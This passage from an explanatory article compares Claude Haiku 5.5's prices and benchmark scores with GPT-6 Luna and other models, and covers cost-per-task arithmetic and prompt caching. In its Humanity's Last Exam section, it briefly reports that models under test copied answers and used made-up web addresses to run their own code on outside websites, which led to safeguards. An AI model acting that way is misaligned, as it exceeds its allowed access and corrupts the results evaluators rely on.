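| Conditions | Haiku | Check | Sonnet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free check that finds every failure | 5 | 0 | 20 | 25 |
| Free check that finds half the failures | 5 | 0 | 10 | 15 |
| Sonnet checks, with 20,000 input and 500 output tokens per task | 5 | 91 | 20 | 116 |
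| Sonnet checks, with 500 input and 4,000 output tokens per task | 5 | 22 | 20 | 47 |
| Free check that finds every failure, prompt over 100,000 tokens | 25 | 0 | 20 | 45 |

A check that misses errors lowers the bill. If it finds only half the failures, the total falls from 25% to 15% of the cost of using Sonnet throughout, but a tenth of all the answers are undetected errors. If Sonnet costs 5 cents a task, the customer saves $42.50 over 1,000 tasks and gets 100 of these errors. Using Sonnet throughout would have been cheaper if each error costs more than 42.5 cents to fix. Sonnet makes mistakes too, so a fair comparison would include only the errors beyond those Sonnet would have made.

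Errors from a model at low effort can be hard to notice. Martin writes that when effort is set too low, typically "the answer looks finished, but it's built on partial information." A program can confirm that a label is on the permitted list but not that it is correct. The method works best when failure is obvious, such as when a test fails, a form returns an error or the figures on an invoice don't add up.

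Using Sonnet to check Haiku's answers saves money only if the answer is long compared with the prompt. To check a 500-token summary of a 20,000-token report, Sonnet has to read the report, and that accounts for most of the cost of having Sonnet write the summary itself. With Haiku's attempt and the repeated tasks added, the customer pays 116% of the price of using Sonnet alone. A long answer to a short prompt costs much less to check than to write, because Sonnet's price for reading a token is a fifth of its price for generating one. Haiku could check its own work for very little money, but it may miss an error for the same reason that it made it.

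Half a minute of a person's work at $24 an hour costs 20 cents, more than four times the price of the whole summary from Sonnet. A customer who has to check every answer by hand therefore gains little from a cheaper model and may do better with the model that makes fewer mistakes.

For prompts over 100,000 tokens, Haiku costs a quarter as much as Sonnet. If Haiku tries every task first and Sonnet redoes the failures, the total is 45% of the cost of using Sonnet alone when 80% of Haiku's attempts succeed, and 75% when half succeed. Both figures assume a perfect, free check of Haiku's answers. Haiku can cost more than Sonnet when Sonnet has already stored the text. For example, a question about a stored 150,000-token document, with a 1,000-token answer, costs about 2.5 cents on Sonnet and 7.75 cents on Haiku, which has to read the document from the beginning.

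When Haiku fails, giving Sonnet the original task is usually cheaper than giving it the whole failed attempt. An attempt of 10,000 tokens costs 0.5 cents for Haiku to produce and 2 cents for Sonnet to read. On the Claude API, Haiku's reasoning stays in the conversation after a switch to Sonnet 5.5 unless the developer removes it, so it can add to this cost. Starting again also keeps a wrong approach out of Sonnet's input. The user still has to wait for both models, which makes the method less suitable for live support.

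Preventing failures may be better than paying for second attempts. In a customer support test that Martin describes, Opus 5 at low effort got 98.9% of the tickets right at 2.6 cents each, while Sonnet 5 at low effort got 88.9% right at 1 cent each. Claude Code then read the failed tickets and added rules to the prompt, which raised Sonnet 5 to 98.9% at the same cost. Passing the failures to Opus instead would have brought the average cost to about 1.3 cents per ticket, even if a perfect check had identified them. On 14 tickets kept out of the tuning, the new setup scored 90.5%, so part of the gain was specific to the tickets that Claude Code had read. The original setup, which used Opus 4.8, had scored 78.6% on those 14 tickets at about five times the cost.

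## Benchmark results published by Anthropic

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that people give to several models in order to compare them. Anthropic published results for Haiku 5.5 on seven benchmarks and reported one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, both with and without tools. These are the scores, as Rijo reproduced them:

| Test | Type of work | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku 4.5 |
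|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | Knowledge work | 1620 | 1840 | 1437 | 735 |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Knowledge work | 1578 | 1824 | 1336 | 614 |
| OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | Computer use | 72.4% | 83.9% | 48.9% | 15.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | Academic questions | 45.9% | 56.9% | no score | 10.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Academic questions | 57.4% | 64.5% | no score | 18.7% |
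| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Coding by agents | 39.2% | 70.6% | 16.4% | 0.0% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | Coding by agents | 46.4% | 52.1% (xhigh effort) | 42.4% | no score |
| Chartography, no tools | Reading charts | 46.4% | 61.6% | 29.1% | 6.4% |

Higher is better in every row. The first two rows are ratings, which have no maximum, and the rest are percentages. Anthropic labels the Sonnet column "For reference", since Sonnet 5.5 is a larger and much more expensive model.

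### What the model has to do in each test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two larger models, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, explains how the company ran Terminal-Bench, Humanity's Last Exam and Chartography about five weeks before Haiku 5.5 came out. Anthropic probably tested Haiku in much the same way, and the details of these tests below come from that document.

The two knowledge-work tests, GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, come from Artificial Analysis, and their results are ratings. GDPval-AA covers real professional work from 44 occupations, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位's *Claude新Haiku发布！暴击GPT-6 Luna，比梁文谷还便宜，OpenAI只能送重置卡挽尊* (2026)). It builds on GDPval, a set of tasks that OpenAI published in 2025. Professionals based those tasks on their own jobs. For example, the model might have to produce a finished nursing care plan.

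In OSWorld, the model operates a real computer to complete long, multi-step tasks. One task in the original 2024 version was to update a bookkeeping spreadsheet from a folder of recent receipts. A program then checked whether the files on the computer were correct. The "offline subset" presumably leaves out tasks that need the live internet. 量子位 asked Haiku 5.5 to do a small task of this kind, adding the prices of two competing models to the table on Anthropic's launch page. Haiku did it by running a script in the browser's developer console instead of editing the table's elements one by one.

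Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that the model carries out by typing commands. They include speeding up programs that run on graphics chips, simulating physics, designing mechanical parts and writing proofs that a computer can check. Many would be hard for a professional programmer without scientific training. Anthropic gave the larger models 10 or 15 attempts at each task and averaged the results.

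FrontierCode also tests coding by agents. The table shows scores on the benchmark's Main set, so they can't be compared with Fable 5's much lower scores on the 50 hardest tasks.

Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from dozens of academic subjects, written to be difficult even for specialists. One sample question asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Claude Opus 4.6 marks the answers. In the version with tools, the model being tested can search the web, open pages and run code. Anthropic blocks websites known to discuss the exam and has a model check the records of each attempt for copied answers, which it marks as wrong. Anthropic also stops the model being tested from opening web addresses it has made up. In earlier tests, a model could use such addresses to run its own code on outside websites.

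Chartography, from the data company Surge AI, has 100 tasks on specialised charts, such as survival curves from medical trials, wind roses and contour maps. A typical question might ask for the month in which half the patients in a trial were still alive. Experts set an acceptable range for each answer, because some charts can't be read as precisely as others. The model has to read the chart from the image alone unless it is given tools, which let it crop the image and measure it with code.

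### How to read the two ratings

Ratings like these come from comparing two models' work on the same task and recording which is better. As with chess ratings, a model's rating rises when it wins a comparison, and rises more when it beats a highly rated opponent. When Artificial Analysis introduced GDPval-AA, it used an AI model as the judge and did not tell the judge which model had produced which file.

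If both tests use the standard chess scale, known as Elo, the share of comparisons that model A should win against model B is

share = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

with a tie counting as half a win. For Haiku 5.5 against Luna on GDPval-AA, the difference in the exponent is 1437 − 1620 = −183. Dividing by 400 gives −0.4575, and 10 to that power is about 0.35. The share is therefore 1/1.35, or about 74%. The same calculation for the other pairs gives these results:

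| Haiku 5.5 against | GDPval-AA gap | Share won | AA-Briefcase gap | Share won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | +885 | 99% | +964 | 99% or more |
| GPT-6 Luna | +183 | 74% | +242 | 80% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | −220 | 22% | −246 | 20% |

Only the gaps between ratings matter. Adding 1,000 to every model's rating would change nothing, so Haiku's 1620 does not make it 13% better than Luna, at 1437. The win percentages are predicted from the ratings, not counted from actual contests between two models. The gaps with Haiku 4.5 are so wide that the exact percentages show little more than that the older model would almost never win.

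A model can win a comparison with work that isn't good enough to use. Two models might both produce a correct budget, one with a clearer layout, or both might get the total wrong. Haiku could win 74% of the comparisons in either case. A company can't learn from a rating how often it would have to correct Haiku's work.

The choice of judge can also affect scores. DRACO, a test of research reports, uses an AI judge as well, and Anthropic cites a finding that changing that judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points out of 100 but leaves the models in the same order. If the same is true of GDPval-AA, the order of Sonnet, Haiku and Luna is more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

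### The gains over Haiku 4.5

This table shows how many percentage points Haiku 5.5 is ahead of or behind each of the other models:

| Test | Haiku 4.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Sonnet 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.1 | +56.7 | +23.5 | −11.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | +35.7 | no score | −11.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | +38.7 | no score | −7.1 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | +39.2 | +22.8 | −31.4 |
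| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | no score | +4.0 | −5.7 |
| Chartography, no tools | +40.0 | +17.3 | −15.2 |

Haiku 5.5's largest gain over Haiku 4.5 is in computer use. Its gains on Chartography, Terminal-Bench and the exam with tools are all close to 40 points. Haiku 4.5 scored 0.0% on Terminal-Bench. If Anthropic gave it 990 attempts, as it did the larger models, then it failed every one, since a single success would have appeared as 0.1%.

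Long tasks exaggerate differences between models. Suppose an OSWorld task takes 40 steps, all of which must succeed, and each step is equally likely to fail. Haiku 5.5's score of 72.4% then corresponds to an error rate of 0.8% per step, and Haiku 4.5's 15.7% to 4.5% per step. At those error rates, the models would complete 96% and 79% of five-step tasks, a gap of 17 points instead of 57. This is a simplification, since real agents can notice and undo some of their mistakes, but customers with short tasks should expect a much smaller improvement than the table suggests.

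Some of the improvement may come from higher technical limits. Haiku 4.5 shrinks images more, which can make small labels on a chart or screen unreadable, and a long terminal job can produce more text than its smaller context window holds. The exam score may also have risen because Haiku 5.5's training data included some of the answers. The questions have been public since early 2025, and the training data runs to June 2026. Blocking websites during the test does not correct for this.

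Haiku 5.5 also compares well with some of Anthropic's larger models from earlier in 2026. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic reported 39.2% for Haiku, 42.0% for Fable 5 and 52.3% for Opus 5. On Chartography without tools, Haiku scored 46.4%, higher than the 42.6% of Fable 5.1, which cost a hundred times as much per token when Haiku came out. Sonnet 5.5 improved on these tests as well, scoring 70.6% on Terminal-Bench, compared with 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Much of Haiku's progress therefore seems to come from changes Anthropic made across the 5.5 generation.

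### The lead over Luna and the gap to Sonnet

Riley counted six tests with scores for both Haiku 5.5 and Luna, and Haiku is ahead on all six. Its leads of 17 to 24 points on OSWorld, Terminal-Bench and Chartography are too large to be due to chance. Anthropic gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error in a score) of 1.6 to 2 points for its larger models on Terminal-Bench. That is about what one gets by treating the 660 to 990 attempts as independent, so it seems to leave out the chance variation from which 66 tasks are in the test. Including that variation could raise the standard error of Haiku's score to about 6 points, still far less than its lead of 22.8.

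The 4-point lead on FrontierCode is much less certain. On a test of 300 tasks with one attempt at each, for instance, two equally good models would often score about 4 points apart. This result gives a developer little basis for choosing between Haiku and Luna for coding, and Terminal-Bench tests harder and more scientific work than most companies need.

Press reports differ on how Haiku compares with Sonnet 5.5. Gangwar wrote that Haiku approaches Sonnet's results, while 量子位 concluded that it can't replace Sonnet. Both are right about some of the tests. Haiku scores 89% as high as Sonnet on FrontierCode and on the exam with tools, but only 56% as high on Terminal-Bench, which fits Anthropic's advice to use a larger model for complex coding.

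The relative gap between Haiku and Sonnet is larger in failure rates than in success rates. Haiku fails 27.6% of OSWorld tasks and Sonnet fails 16.1%, so Haiku fails about 1.7 times as often. On Terminal-Bench it fails about twice as often. The savings from trying Haiku first and sending its failures to Sonnet depend on how often Haiku fails. If checking were free and perfect and both models used the same number of tokens, this method would cost about a third as much as using Sonnet alone at Haiku's OSWorld success rate, and about two thirds as much at its Terminal-Bench rate.

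On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku scored 57.4% with tools, about the same as Sonnet without them (56.9%). Giving Haiku a search tool may therefore help as much on difficult factual questions as switching to Sonnet, though search fees add to the cost.

Haiku can also do well alongside another model. 量子位 reports that Devin, Cognition's coding agent, scored 66.2% on FrontierCode with Opus 5.5 as the main model and Haiku 5.5 as its subagent, higher than either model scored alone and 14 points above Sonnet. This result supports Anthropic's advice to use Haiku for parts of a larger coding job. It is hard to tell how much Haiku contributed, because Devin's own software and the extra attempts that a second model makes possible could also have raised the score.

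### Effort settings behind the scores

Haiku 5.5's scores on GDPval-AA and OSWorld are from max effort. 量子位 gives the results at low effort as well:

| Test | Haiku 5.5, low | Haiku 5.5, max | Haiku 4.5, max | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2.1 | 1125 | 1620 | 735 | 1437 |
| OSWorld 2.1 | 42.0% | 72.4% | 15.7% | 48.9% |

Haiku 4.5 has no effort settings, so "max" presumably means a large reasoning budget for that model. Even at low effort, Haiku 5.5 scores far higher on both tests, at a small fraction of the cost per task. Customers who switch from Haiku 4.5 therefore get most of the improvement without paying for long reasoning.

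Haiku 5.5's lead over Luna depends on the effort setting. At low effort, Haiku is 7 points behind Luna's published score on OSWorld and 312 rating points behind on GDPval-AA. On the standard rating scale, a 312-point gap means Haiku would win only about 14% of comparisons. Luna's scores may come from its own highest setting, which would make this comparison unfair to Haiku, but a customer still can't assume Haiku will beat Luna at every effort setting.

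For this kind of work, effort can matter more than the choice of model. Raising Haiku's effort from low to max adds 495 points to its GDPval-AA rating, more than twice the gap between Haiku at max and Sonnet 5.5.

Few customers are likely to run Haiku at max effort for ordinary work, because it can be very slow, as Willison's pelican drawings showed. If scores rise steadily with effort, a customer who uses the default setting, medium, should expect a score between 42.0% and 72.4% on OSWorld.

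The other rows are probably from max effort too, since Anthropic used it for the larger models on Terminal-Bench and Chartography. The only exception marked in the table is Sonnet's FrontierCode score, which is from xhigh, one step below max. If Haiku's score on that test is from max, the 5.7-point gap compares the two models at different effort settings. Sonnet might score a little higher at max.

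### Where the scores for Luna come from

Anthropic says it generally takes scores for other companies' models from the developers or from public leaderboards, and sometimes runs the tests itself. Two models in the same row may therefore have been tested under different conditions.

If each Chartography answer is scored as either right or wrong, Luna's 29.1 must come from a different number of runs than the Claude scores. Anthropic averages five runs of 100 tasks, so one more correct answer adds 0.2 points. The three Claude scores, 46.4, 6.4 and 61.6, are all multiples of 0.2, but 29.1 is not. Surge AI may have produced Luna's score, as it did the score for an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that Anthropic quoted in September.

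The software used to run the model can also differ. On Terminal-Bench, Anthropic ran its models in a stripped-down mode of Claude Code, while the public leaderboard's score for GPT-5.6 Sol came from OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Such programs pass the model's commands to the computer and shorten its history when it grows too long, and some do this better than others. Anthropic found that these differences affect scores less on version 4.0 of the test than on earlier versions. The differences are unlikely to explain why Haiku scored more than twice as high as Luna, but they could account for a gap of a few points.

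Luna has no score on Humanity's Last Exam, so the table doesn't show which of the two small models is better at difficult academic questions.

Maier (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, raises a more general objection in *Both Columns, One Vendor*. He complains that Anthropic's launch page for Opus 5.5 compares two of the company's own models in a way that nobody outside the company can check, though he does not accuse Anthropic of dishonesty. He also argues that a company can change the quality of a model it hosts without its customers being able to tell.

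The objection applies less to Haiku 5.5, because several of these tests are open to outsiders. Artificial Analysis runs its own comparisons, Surge AI has published the Chartography tasks and accepted answers, and Terminal-Bench has a public leaderboard. Past scores on the leaderboard have been close to Anthropic's, at 51.8% against Anthropic's 52.3% for Opus 5 and 44.5% against 42.0% for Fable 5. Anthropic's score for Fable 5 was the lower one, so there is no sign in these cases that the company inflated its results. Maier's second point still holds, since a score from October can't guarantee how the model will perform later.

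### No tests of sorting or summarising

Anthropic chose which tests to publish, and most of them involve long or difficult work. OSWorld is a reasonable guide to browser work, and the coding tests are relevant to subagents. But the table has no test of classification, routing, extraction or summarising, the jobs Anthropic mentions first in describing what Haiku is for.

One reason may be that good models already do so well on simple sorting that a test would barely distinguish them. If Haiku and Luna both label 97% of emails correctly, the choice between them depends on price, speed and how well each follows the required format. A large lead on Terminal-Bench would not matter to a company that only sorts emails. Such scores are a poor guide to how well a model does simple work. Haiku 4.5 solved no Terminal-Bench tasks, yet Anthropic sold it for a year as a model for everyday, high-volume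 use.

On Chartography, Fable 5.1 led Opus 5 by 13 points without tools, but by only about 3 points (86.2% to 83.0%) when both could crop and measure the images with code. Even on related tasks, Haiku's 17-point lead over Luna might shrink in the same way for a customer who lets both models use such tools.

A company that wants to sort emails can run its own test cheaply. At the email length used earlier, sending 500 emails to Haiku 5.5 without reasoning costs about 2 cents. Most of the expense is in determining the correct labels, which costs $100 if a person paid $24 an hour spends half a minute on each email.

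When two models label the same emails, only the emails that exactly one model labels correctly help show which is better. Suppose that, of the 500 emails, Haiku alone is right on 20 and Luna alone is right on 10. Two equally good models would split those 30 emails at least this unevenly about one time in ten, so the company would need more emails before it could be confident that Haiku is better. It can keep the labelled set and run it again every month for another 2 cents, which would reveal any large change in the hosted model's quality.

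## Price and independent test results compared with GPT-6 Luna and other small models

GPT-6 Luna is the cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-6 range and the closest competitor to Haiku 5.5. OpenAI released it on September 22, 2026, together with the larger GPT-6 Sol. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Luna, and $2 and $10 for Sol. Haiku 5.5 costs the same as Luna for short prompts, and Sonnet 5.5 costs the same as Sol, so each company's small model is a twentieth of the price of its middle one.

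Luna reached this price in two steps within eight weeks. Until July 30 its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost $1 for input, the same as Haiku 4.5, and $6 for output. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* reported that OpenAI then cut both prices by 80% and credited improvements in its models and the systems that run them. In a passage Willison quoted, OpenAI said more efficient code for its graphics chips had cut serving costs by 20%, so most of the price cut must have had other causes. GPT-6 Luna then halved the input price and cut the output price by 58%. On the day of its release, Willison found only two OpenAI models that had been cheaper, both from 2025 and both far weaker. Haiku 4.5's price did not change in that time, and by late September it was ten times Luna's.

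### Different prices for long prompts

For prompts of up to 100,000 tokens, the two companies charge the same for almost every item. Both charge $0.01 per million tokens to read cached text and $0.125 to store it. Both halve their token prices for batches, add 10% for processing in a chosen region and charge $10 for 1,000 web searches.

Haiku's prices rise fivefold above 100,000 tokens. Luna's rise only above 272,000, according to Willison, and then to $0.20 and $0.75. These are the costs of a request with 2,000 output tokens:

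| Prompt length | Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna | Haiku's cost relative to Luna's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | $0.011 | $0.011 | equal |
| 150,000 tokens | $0.080 | $0.016 | 5 times |
| 272,000 tokens | $0.141 | $0.028 | 5 times |
| 300,000 tokens | $0.155 | $0.062 | 2.5 times |

The last row assumes that OpenAI, like Anthropic, applies the higher prices to the whole request. If it applied them only to the tokens beyond 272,000, Luna would cost about 3.4 cents.

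A company that summarises 10,000 documents of 150,000 tokens each would pay $800 with Haiku and $160 with Luna. Willison concluded that above 100,000 tokens Luna "looks like a much better deal", and on price he is clearly right. But if the customer can split each document into two prompts of 75,000 tokens, both models cost the same.

Agents can run into the difference even without a long document. The agent described earlier starts with a 5,000-token prompt, which grows by 5,000 tokens with each step. Without caching, the input for thirty steps costs about 74 cents on Haiku and 23 cents on Luna. The agent would not reach Luna's higher prices until its 55th step.

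All these figures assume that a text has the same number of tokens on both models, which is unlikely because the two companies use different tokenizers. If Haiku's tokenizer produces 20% more tokens than Luna's, for example, short requests cost 20% more on Haiku. A document of 90,000 tokens on Luna would then be 108,000 tokens on Haiku and cost 5.4 cents to read, six times as much as on Luna. Customers can find the real ratio for their own material by sending a sample to both models and comparing the billed token counts.

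### Cost per finished task

Even when two models have the same prices and tokenizers, one can cost more to complete a task if it writes more, reasons for longer, takes more steps or fails more often.

In June, Artificial Analysis (2026) began publishing a cost per task, which is the total cost of running a model through its tests divided by the number of tasks. Its *GPT-5.6 Luna vs Claude Sonnet 5* lists a cost per task at low effort of $0.01 for GPT-5.6 Luna and $0.51 for Sonnet 5. At the prices in force from July 30, Sonnet 5 cost 10 times as much as GPT-5.6 Luna for input and about 8 times as much for output, but its cost per task was about 50 times as high. Because $0.01 is rounded, the true ratio could be anywhere from 34 to about 100. Even a ratio of 34 is far more than the prices explain, so Sonnet 5 probably used several times as many tokens.

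That measure counts failed tasks along with successful ones. A customer who needs a result can use another formula:

cost per finished task = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

A model that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, so each success costs twice the price of an attempt.

HAL, a Princeton University leaderboard, lists both cost and accuracy, so the cost per solved task can be calculated for Haiku 4.5. The entry *Claude Haiku 4.5 High (October 2025)* covers two tests. On ScienceAgentBench, the model solved 24 of 102 scientific programming tasks (23.53%) for $3.41, or about 14 cents per solved task. On a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software, it solved 22 tasks (44%) for $65.31, or about $2.97 each. The price per token was the same on both tests. HAL marks only the SWE-bench result as an efficient trade-off between cost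 and accuracy, so that run was the better value for its kind of work despite its much higher cost per solved task.

By this formula, Anthropic's OSWorld scores (72.4% for Haiku 5.5 and 48.9% for Luna) make Haiku cheaper per finished task if an attempt costs less than 1.48 times as much as Luna's. The limit is 2.4 times on Terminal-Bench and only 1.09 times on FrontierCode. Haiku's OSWorld score comes from max effort, which can use many times more tokens than low effort, so its cost per attempt could easily exceed these limits.

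The formula can mislead when someone has to check the work. Suppose an attempt at a computer task costs 0.3 cents on Haiku at low effort and 10.8 cents at max, the same 36-fold ratio as Willison's pelican drawings. With the OSWorld success rates of 42.0% and 72.4%, a finished task costs 0.7 cents at low effort and 15 cents at max. Low effort looks like an easy choice, even though it fails more than half the time. If a person spends 20 cents' worth of time checking each attempt, however, the totals are 48 cents at low effort and 43 cents at max, and the more expensive setting wins. The check belongs in the formula:

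(cost per attempt + cost per check) ÷ success rate

The formula also assumes that any failed task might succeed on another attempt. But a model with a 50% success rate may solve the same half of the tasks every time and never solve the rest. One pass over 100 tasks would still produce 50 successes for the price of 100 attempts, as the formula predicts, but retries would not complete the other 50. The formula leaves out the cost of unnoticed errors as well.

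### Outside ratings of Haiku 5.5

Few independent results for Haiku 5.5 have appeared. The most useful are the two Artificial Analysis ratings in Anthropic's launch table, because an outside firm runs both tests and judges the work. However, the tasks in one of the tests, GDPval-AA, come from OpenAI, which makes Luna.

On GDPval-AA, Haiku's rating is 1620 at max effort and Luna's is 1437. Artificial Analysis fixes the scale by setting DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a low-cost Chinese model, at 1600 when it runs at max effort. If the same reference point applied in early October, Haiku at max effort would win about 53% of comparisons with DeepSeek, and Luna would win about 28%. Haiku's rating falls to 1125 at low effort, at which it would win about 6%.

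Haiku also leads Luna on AA-Briefcase, a stronger test of whether the work is usable. Its 91 tasks come from business projects that each run over several weeks, with source files such as emails, spreadsheets and interview transcripts. The rating combines the quality of the analysis and presentation with pass-or-fail checks on the content, so a model can't earn its rating through presentation alone. Artificial Analysis divides the judging among models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to reduce bias towards any one company's models, so Haiku's lead is unlikely to come from a Claude judge that prefers Claude's style.

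Independent figures also support Anthropic's low scores for Haiku 4.5. Epoch AI's *Claude Haiku 4.5* gives it 143 on the research group's capability index, where the best model has 173. Haiku 4.5 ranked 16th of 144 models when it came out and now ranks 109th of 240. A large improvement over it is therefore less impressive than it would have been a year ago, and a comparison with current competitors is more informative.

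### Google's and the open-weight models

The best outside comparisons for the other small models use different tests and dates:

| Model | Outside result | Date (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Reference point of 1600 on GDPval-AA | October |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | One of the two leading models with downloadable weights on the Intelligence Index | October 27 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Same Intelligence Index score as GPT-5.6 Luna | August 17 |
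| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Third in output speed among more than 250 models | Autumn |

DeepSeek and Qwen are *open-weight* models, so anyone can download them and run them on their own hardware or pay one of several companies to host them. Qwen 3.8 27B has just 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but Willison noted that it scored only one point below a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion. A company that has its own hardware or must keep its data in-house may prefer such a model to Haiku or Luna.

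量子位 found that Haiku 5.5 costs less than even DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's off-peak rates for prompts within 100,000 tokens, except on cached input. That exception matters most for agents. Google's older Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite cost $0.25 for input and $1.50 for output in July. Those prices are two and a half to three times Haiku's short-prompt prices but lower than its long-prompt prices.

The press disagreed about how Haiku compares with its competitors. 量子位 wrote that Haiku had overtaken the Chinese models DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on benchmark scores. The French trade publication LeMagIT (2026), in *Claude Haiku 5.5*, judged that Haiku struggles to match Luna and its Chinese competitors on performance for the price. For short prompts, Haiku has the same prices as Luna and higher ratings, which counts against LeMagIT's judgment unless Haiku needs many more tokens to earn those ratings.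 LeMagIT's judgment is better supported for long prompts. 量子位's claim about DeepSeek also seems too strong, given the near-tie on GDPval-AA.

A later DeepSeek release may already have overtaken Haiku on GDPval-AA. The number in DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 appears to be a date, October 17, ten days after Haiku came out. The new version would lead Haiku if it scored just over 20 rating points higher than the previous one.

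### Haiku and Luna on the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. It introduced version 5 on October 27, with Opus 5.5 in first place at 58 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, which reduces the risk that a model has seen them in training.

The firm's page on Haiku 4.5 recommends Haiku 5.5 in its place. Haiku 4.5 scores 7, against a median of 44 for comparable models. Anthropic's published scores allow part of the index to be calculated for Haiku 5.5 and Luna. AA-Briefcase counts for 15% of the total, after its rating is converted by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Terminal-Bench counts for 10%.

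| Model | Points from AA-Briefcase | Points from Terminal-Bench | Sum, out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8.1 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.3 | 1.6 | 7.9 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

To catch up, Luna would have to average about 5.5 percentage points more than Haiku on the other tests. That is possible, since those tests cover subjects on which Anthropic published no comparison with Luna, including physics, scientific research and factual knowledge. Artificial Analysis also runs Terminal-Bench itself, so its results may differ from Anthropic's.

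One of the remaining tests, AutomationBench-AA, is closer to the work customers give Haiku. It has 657 tasks in simulated versions of business programs such as Gmail, Salesforce and Zendesk, and covers areas including sales and customer support. A model gets no credit for a task if it breaks something it should have left alone. The test counts for only 5% of the index, so a company that wants to automate such work should look at a model's result on this test separately.

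Scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. Haiku 4.5 scored 17 on an earlier version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*. GPT-5.6 Luna's score fell from 52 in August to 37 in a later comparison, after the firm changed its tests.

The cost of running the index also depends on its contents. Haiku 4.5 cost $0.21 per task on the earlier version and $0.53 on version 5. The same text would cost between 7 and 34 cents on Haiku 5.5, depending on how many prompts pass 100,000 tokens, though the cost would be higher if Haiku 5.5 reasoned more and so produced more text. Some prompts are likely to pass 100,000 tokens. GDP.pdf, for example, tests models on professional documents that average 46 pages per task, and Artificial Analysis sends an image of each page as well as its text. At Haiku 5.5's usual rate for images, 46 letter-size pages take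 about 130,000 tokens before any text. Haiku's higher prices would apply to such a prompt, while Luna might well stay below its threshold of 272,000 tokens.

Artificial Analysis measured GPT-5.6 Luna at 160 tokens per second at xhigh effort. Willison's two drawings suggest that Haiku 5.5 runs at roughly 219 to 267. The three fastest models in Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* are Celeris-1, K2 Horizon and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so customers who care most about speed have alternatives to both Haiku and Luna.

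### How often a model guesses wrongly

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures whether a model that doesn't know a fact admits it or makes something up. It has 3,000 questions from fields such as law, health and business. The *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it answered partly or declined.

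Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 300 wrong and declines 300. Its hallucination rate is the 300 wrong answers divided by the 600 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 50%. A second model answers only 200 correctly, gets 80 wrong and declines 720, for a rate of 10%. The second model gives users fewer correct answers, but also fewer wrong ones.

The published leaders show that high accuracy and a low hallucination rate do not always go together. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters judging by its name, has one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 8%. Claude Fable 5.2 at max effort has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so Fable was wrong on about 12% of the questions, more than half of the 21% it did not answer correctly.

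Anthropic's launch results include Haiku 5.5's accuracy on difficult academic questions but not how often it guesses when it should decline to answer. For customer support, how often it guesses can matter more, because an invented refund rule may do more harm than passing the question to a person. A company can test Haiku 5.5 or Luna for this by removing the relevant policy from the prompt, asking about it, and counting how often the model invents an answer.

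## Cheaper cache reads on Sonnet 5.5 and monthly API credits

Anthropic announced two other changes on the day it released Haiku 5.5. It halved the price of cache reads on Sonnet 5.5, which mainly lowers the cost of running agents, and it added a monthly API credit to its Max and Team subscriptions.

### How prompt caching works

Many requests begin with the same text. A shop's support assistant, for example, might send a 20,000-token policy manual with every customer's question. Without caching, the model processes the manual from the beginning each time, and the shop pays the full input price each time. With caching, the requests go like this:

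1. The first request contains the manual, followed by a question. The model processes the manual and the API stores the results. For the manual, the shop pays the *cache write* price, which is 25% above the normal input price.
2. The second request begins with the same manual and ends with a different question. The API loads the stored results, so the model has to process only the question. For the manual, the shop now pays the much lower *cache read* price.
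3. Each read restarts the five-minute storage period. If no request uses the manual in that time, the next one has to write it to the cache again.

Sending the manual to Haiku 5.5 costs 0.2 cents per request without caching. With caching, it costs 0.25 cents for the first request and 0.02 cents for each one after that. Over 1,000 requests in quick succession, caching cuts the cost of the manual from $2.00 to about 20 cents, but it does not reduce the price of the answers.

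A new prompt has to match the stored text from the first token. A model's processing of each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a change near the top of the prompt makes the stored work after that point unusable. Developers therefore put the fixed material (tool descriptions, instructions, documents) first and the new question last. A prompt that includes the current time can still use the cache if the time comes at the end rather than the top.

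Developers have to turn caching on. They can add one field to the request and let the API manage the cache as the conversation grows, which Anthropic recommends for most uses. Alternatively, they can mark the exact points up to which the API should store the text.

### Cache prices

These are the current prices per million tokens for five-minute and one-hour storage:

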